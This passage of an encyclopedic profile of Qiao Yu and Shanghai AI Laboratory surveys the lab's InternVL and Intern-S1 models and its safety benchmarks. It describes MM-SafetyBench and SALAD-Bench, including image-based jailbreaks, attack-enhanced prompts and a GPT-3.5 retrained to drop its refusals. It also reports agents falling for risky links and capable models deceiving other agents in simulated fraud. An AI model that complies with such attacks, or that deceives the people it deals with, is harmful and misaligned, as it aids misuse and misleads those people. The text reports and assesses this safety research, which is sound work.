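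The largest models improved less. At 78 billion weights, InternVL2.5 scored 70.1% and InternVL3 72.2%, a difference of about 19 questions out of 900. *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis* (2025) notes that InternVL3's score was still a record for an open model. InternVL3.5 followed in August 2025, and *From Charts to Code* (2025) lists the newer Qwen3 as its language model. The largest version, with 241 billion weights, scored 77.7%. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5, released the same month, scored 84.2%.

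The newest branch of the family can generate images as well as interpret them. In *InternVL-U*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2026) added an image generator to a multimodal language model, for a total of four billion weights. The two parts represent pictures differently, because the features that help a model recognise a dog leave out much of the detail needed to draw one. For difficult requests, such as a physics diagram or a picture containing text, the training data include written reasoning that turns a vague instruction into a detailed plan. Tian and colleagues reported that InternVL-U consistently beat BAGEL, a 14-billion-weight model from ByteDance, at generating and editing images. But BAGEL uses only about seven billion of its weights at a time, so the difference in the computing power needed to run the two models is smaller than the difference in their total size.

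Qiao is a coauthor of all these InternVL papers but never the first author. He was 14th of 15 authors on the original, with Jifeng Dai last. The InternVL3.5 paper has more than 70 authors, including Limin Wang and Kaipeng Zhang, who had worked with Qiao on temporal segment networks and center loss. On *InternVL-U* he is 27th of 29. Seven other people share first authorship of that paper, and the corresponding authors are Kai Chen and Hongjie Zhang.

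There is also some evidence that Wenhai Wang and Dai supervised the daily work. Zhaoyang Liu, a doctoral student in Hong Kong who worked on InternVL as an intern at the laboratory from 2023 to 2025, names them as the people Liu worked with there and does not mention Qiao. Most likely, Qiao helped to provide the people, computers and general direction, while Wang, Dai and their younger colleagues designed and trained the models. Several of them had worked with Qiao for years, so building up the group may have been his most important contribution.

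### The laboratory's models in 2026

Under Zhou, the laboratory has made scientific research a central use for its models. On 4 February 2026 it released Intern-S1-Pro, a multimodal model for science with a trillion weights. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) compared the model's design to 512 experts on standby, with the eight most suitable working on each problem and using about 22 billion weights.

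The "experts" are interchangeable blocks of the network, and the model chooses eight of them separately for each token. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the technical report by the Intern-S1-Pro Team, explains that the design splits the experts into eight groups, one for each processor, and picks the best from each group. The eight chosen are therefore not always the eight with the highest scores overall, but every processor gets the same amount of work and none runs out of memory.

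For the training data, the developers used the largest InternVL3.5 model to write descriptions of figures cut from scientific papers, because the original captions often explain what a figure means without describing what is in it. These and other descriptions came to about 270 billion tokens. In July 2026 the laboratory also launched 书生·端砚, a platform meant to take scientists from a hypothesis to a physical experiment.

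Qiao's connection with this work is much less clear than his connection with InternVL. The title page of *Intern-S1-Pro* credits only the team. The report on the previous model, *Intern-S1* (2025), lists its authors alphabetically, so being listed would not show what a person did. Qiao's management post is too general to justify crediting him with either model.

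## His work and public statements on the safety of large models

Qiao's best-documented remarks on AI safety are from 5 July 2024, when he spoke at Concordia AI's forum on the most advanced AI systems at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, he presented the laboratory's safety evaluations, which systematically test whether a model produces harmful outputs or has dangerous abilities. He also presented research on alignment, the attempt to make a model behave as its developers and users intend. This research included work on several AI agents acting together and on test sets for models that take both pictures and text.

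In the discussion afterwards, Qiao said that understanding of large-model risks remained limited and called for more rigorous methods and tools. He also called for international cooperation, as did Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, who wanted shared definitions of terms such as "red-teaming" (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). These remarks were cautious compared with others that day. Xiong Deyi of Tianjin University, on the same panel, stressed catastrophic misuse, and another speaker, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, spoke of existential risks. Concordia AI's account attributes no such warning to Qiao, but it is only a summary. Concordia AI also posted recordings of the speeches on YouTube.

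Later statements by Qiao on the subject are hard to find in Chinese or English, so this outline is the only available guide to his views. His main point has held up well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 research review, still found a lack of stable scientific consensus and noted that most AI risk management standards predate the current kind of general-purpose system.

Qiao also told the forum that the laboratory belonged to a group drafting a Chinese standard on the "process and rules for generative AI safety evaluations". The group works under the Cyber Security Association of China, which the country's internet regulator oversees. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Jason Zhou, Ng and Tse, May 2024) predicted that the association would focus mainly on cybersecurity and the content models produce. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so the standard's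 title alone doesn't show whether it also covers dangers such as a model escaping human control.

### MM-SafetyBench

By then, Qiao was a senior author on at least two safety benchmarks. The earlier one, from November 2023, is for vision-language models and may be among the test sets he had in mind at the forum.

Developers usually build such models by joining an image encoder to a finished language model, as in the early versions of InternVL. The language model may have learned to refuse harmful requests, but the training that connects it to images often includes no examples of refusal. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) suspected that this left a gap in the models' safety. They found that LLaVA-1.5, then a leading open model, generally refused or gave a warning when a harmful question came with an unrelated picture, but was much more likely to answer when the picture matched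 the question.

To measure the problem, they had GPT-4 write 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios taken from AI companies' usage policies. Eight scenarios are plainly harmful: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, pornography and invasion of privacy. The other five are political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. Each question comes with three images, making 5,040 question-image pairs. One image is a generated picture of the subject, another shows the key words in print, and the third combines the two. The accompanying text refers to the image instead of naming the subject.

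GPT-4 also judged the answers, and a check by three engineers found its judgments about as good as a person's. The rules vary by scenario. On political questions a safe answer is one that gives no opinion, while on legal, financial and health questions the model has to say that it is not qualified and warn of the risks. Liu and colleagues calculated two scores:

attack success rate = unsafe answers / all questions

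refusal rate = refusals / all questions

Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 20 harmfully, refuses 30 and only describes the picture in the other 50 cases. Its attack success rate of 20% overstates its safety, because only 30 of the 80 harmless responses were refusals. The other 50 were harmless because the model misunderstood the question.

The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, with seven billion weights, had these attack success rates, averaged over the scenarios in each group:

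| Input | Eight harmful scenarios | Five political and advice scenarios | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11.4% | 88.4% | 41.0% |
| With generated picture | 16.1% | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| With printed words | 55.2% | 97.6% | 71.5% |
| With both | 55.6% | 98.6% | 72.1% |

The overall rise from 41% to 72% combines two different results. In the harmful scenarios, images made the model about five times as likely to comply, which is a serious failure. In the other five scenarios, the model broke the rules almost nine times out of ten without any image, so images could mostly add little. Many people would not count ordinary financial advice without a disclaimer as a safety failure in the same sense as help with fraud.

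Liu and colleagues tested 12 models, and none combined a low attack success rate with a high refusal rate. IDEFICS, for example, avoided harmful answers largely by producing irrelevant ones. Other models misread the image or failed to follow the instructions. This kind of safety is fragile, because a new version that reads images better could become more dangerous even if it refused just as often.

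Adding a short instruction to refuse harmful requests reduced the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 77% to 16% on a sample of 168 questions, although it helped the other models less. But every question in the benchmark calls for refusal or caution, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The experiment doesn't measure how many harmless questions the instruction would lead a model to refuse.

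Qiao is the last of the six authors. The corresponding authors are Yunshi Lan of East China Normal University and Chao Yang of Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### SALAD-Bench

The second benchmark, *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, February 2024), tests language models on text alone. By then, modern models gave safe answers to about 99% of the questions in some older tests, which made those tests nearly useless for comparing them. *SALAD-Bench* was meant to be broader and harder.

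They divided harm into six domains:

- toxic, unfair or sexual content
- misinformation
- leaks of private data and dangerous information
- malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks
- harm to people's autonomy, including manipulation
- social and economic harm, such as risky financial practices

These are divided into 16 tasks and 66 categories, each with at least 200 questions. The base set has about 21,000 questions, some from earlier collections and others generated by a version of GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues had retrained this version on about 500 harmful examples because the ordinary one tended to refuse such requests. They added 5,000 questions strengthened with known attack methods, 4,000 multiple-choice questions, and 200 questions for comparing the attack methods.

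Paying people to mark so many answers would be slow and expensive. Li and colleagues therefore trained a seven-billion-weight model, MD-Judge, to label each answer safe or unsafe. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged answers that are actually unsafe, and R is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags. On attack questions, MD-Judge scored 0.873, GPT-4 scored 0.827, and LlamaGuard, an earlier safety classifier, scored only 0.085. On ToxicChat, an outside test set, MD-Judge scored 0.644, which was the best of the judges compared but far from reliable. GPT-4 supplied the safety labels for the attack examples in MD-Judge's training data, so MD-Judge may also have learned some of GPT-4's mistakes.

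The main results cover 36 models. A selection shows the pattern:

| Model | Safe answers, base questions | Safe answers, attack questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 99.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 80.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 96.2% | 66.2% |
| InternLM2-20B | 98.2% | 29.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 88.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen-72B | 94.4% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 54.1% | 2.4% |

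All these models are now obsolete, so their ranking matters less than the gap between their results on ordinary questions and on attack questions. InternLM2-20B, from Qiao's own laboratory, came second of the 36 on ordinary questions but gave unsafe answers to 70% of the attack questions. Jason Zhou, Ng and Tse had noted that the technical report on InternLM2 included tests of its performance but not of its safety. SALAD-Bench supplied safety tests that the report lacked.

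The attack scores are low partly because of how Li and colleagues chose the questions. They dropped most of those that models commonly refused, turned the remaining 4,000 or so into about 240,000 attack versions and tried every version on their models. Then they kept the 5,000 that drew unsafe answers from the largest share of models. Gemini's 20% therefore means that it failed on four-fifths of a set chosen for its difficulty, not that four out of five attacks would have succeeded in ordinary use.

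The multiple-choice questions ask a model to pick out the safe or the unsafe answers, as a content moderator might have to. A refusal counts against the model. GPT-4 refused none and got 89% right. Claude refused 62% and was right on only 58% of the rest, for an overall score of 22%. Claude did best on the open questions but badly on these, because recognising harmful material is a different skill from declining to discuss it.

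Li and colleagues also compared methods of attack on Llama-2-7B, using the 200 questions set aside for this purpose. The average human-written attack prompt worked on 11% of the questions, but for 89.5% of them at least one prompt in the collection worked. A model that resists most individual prompts can therefore still fail when an attacker tries many of them.

Defences were just as uneven. Having GPT reword each request before it reached the model lowered the success rate of attacks on Mistral-7B from 94% to 25%, while a reminder to behave responsibly lowered it only to 86%. On Llama-2-13B, the reminder worked better than rewording.

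Qiao was the seventh of eight authors, and the corresponding author was Shao Jing (邵婧), who headed the laboratory's large-model safety team. As with most of his recent papers, he probably supported and oversaw the work on both benchmarks, while Shao, Yang and their colleagues ran it.

### How much a safety score can show

Benchmarks are good for comparing models under the same conditions and for exposing particular weaknesses, since one harmful answer is enough to show that a model can produce it. They are much worse for proving that a model is safe, because a model that has given thousands of safe answers may still give a harmful one. At a forum in September 2026, Cao Yixin (曹艺馨), a researcher at Fudan University, described a model's abilities as a continuous surface that an evaluation touches at only a few points (Lü Qian 吕倩, 2026, *从“说错话”到“做错事”*). Cao added that a self-improving system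 may learn to do well at exactly those points.

Both of Qiao's benchmarks also evaluate what a model writes, but many current systems take actions as well. At the same forum, Shao presented newer results from the laboratory. Agents that operate a computer fell for risky links 50% to 80% of the time when they were focused on a task, and 20% to 50% of the time even with safeguards. In more than 160 simulated indoor scenes, multimodal models failed about 40% of tests involving common physical hazards. Some identified the danger in their written reasoning but still acted unsafely, a failure that a question-and-answer test could easily miss.

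Shao also described simulated financial fraud involving several agents, the kind of interaction that Qiao had mentioned in his talk two years earlier. More capable models were better at deceiving others, and their success increased with the length of the conversation, which a test with a single question and answer would also fail to reveal.

Researchers have also tried to make the question-and-answer tests more informative. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) criticised earlier benchmarks for relying on a single measure and giving too little information about the intent behind a request. Their benchmark labels how severe each harm is and how well the text and the image each conceal it. They ran it on 17 models and compared each model's reasoning with its final answer.

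By August 2025, nearly a hundred large models had gone through the laboratory's testing platform, according to *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), a favourable account of the laboratory's work from the state news service Xinhua Silk Road.

### The AI-45° law

The laboratory's best-known idea about safety, the AI-45° law, came from its director, Zhou Bowen. It holds that a model's safety should rise at the same rate as its capability, so that a graph of one against the other follows a 45-degree line. Zhou presented the law in a speech to the World AI Conference, which *Xinmin Evening News* (2024) covered on 4 July 2024, and returned to it the next day in his closing remarks at the forum where Qiao spoke.

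The AI-45° Law is a recommendation, not a scientific law. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards AI-45° Law* that real development is far from the 45-degree line, with safety lagging far behind. They place "red lines", beyond which the consequences could be catastrophic and irreversible, in the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety low. A "yellow line" before them is an early warning that should trigger stricter testing. Xinhua Silk Road's version also warns that staying above the 45-degree line for long would hold back development.

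A serious difficulty is that an angle on a graph depends on the units. If capability and safety both rise from 50 to 60 on scales of 0 to 100, progress is at exactly 45 degrees. Measuring the same safety improvement on a scale of 0 to 10 makes it a rise from 5 to 6, and the angle falls to about 6 degrees. Capability and safety have no natural common unit, and the benchmarks above show how far a safety score depends on the choice of questions. Yang and colleagues say that developers may depart from the line within a defined range. That makes the law more reasonable as a general aim, but it doesn't solve the problem of measurement.

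Zhou has responded more directly to another objection, that safety and development compete. In July 2026 he told Fan and Jiang that people used to see the two as a tug of war, but that he now preferred to compare them to climbing a mountain, where each step up needs a secure foothold. He said climbers should neither ignore danger to reach the top nor stand still for the sake of safety. The comparison works well where safety research makes a product more useful, as it often does. It is less helpful when a developer has no safe way to advance and a competitor is advancing anyway.

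The paper on the law has four authors, Chao Yang, Chaochao Lu, Wang Yingchun and Zhou, and Qiao is not among them. Yang is apparently the same person who worked on MM-SafetyBench. Wang and Zhou explained the idea at the 2024 forum, and there is no good reason to treat it as Qiao's.

### The frontier risk framework

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI released the first version of a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which made the red and yellow lines more like a procedure. The framework sets separate thresholds for different dangers, so developers do not have to reduce safety to one number, which avoids part of the problem with the 45-degree graph.

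*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's companion report, covers seven areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development that proceeds without human control
- strategic deception, including hidden pursuit of a model's own aims
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For each area, the evaluators consider where a model will operate, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. A model with detailed knowledge of pathogens, for example, is a greater worry if anyone can use it anonymously than if only a few supervised biologists can. The evaluators then place the model in one of three zones. Green allows routine use with continued monitoring, yellow requires stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red means suspending development,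 deployment or both. On paper, the framework is stricter than Zhou's mountain metaphor suggests, because it includes conditions for stopping.

The laboratory tested 18 models and placed all of them in the green and yellow zones. This was reassuring about those models in mid-2025, but AI has advanced a lot since then, and such a result depends on where the evaluators draw the lines and how hard they try to bring out dangerous behaviour. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) likens the framework to those of leading developers elsewhere and calls it China's first comprehensive one for severe risks from general-purpose models. Concordia AI helped to write the framework, so this is not an independent assessment.

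The companion report's title page credits the laboratory as a whole, and Zhou announced the wider safety programme that includes the framework. As assistant director, Qiao may have helped approve or support the work, but there is no direct evidence that he did.
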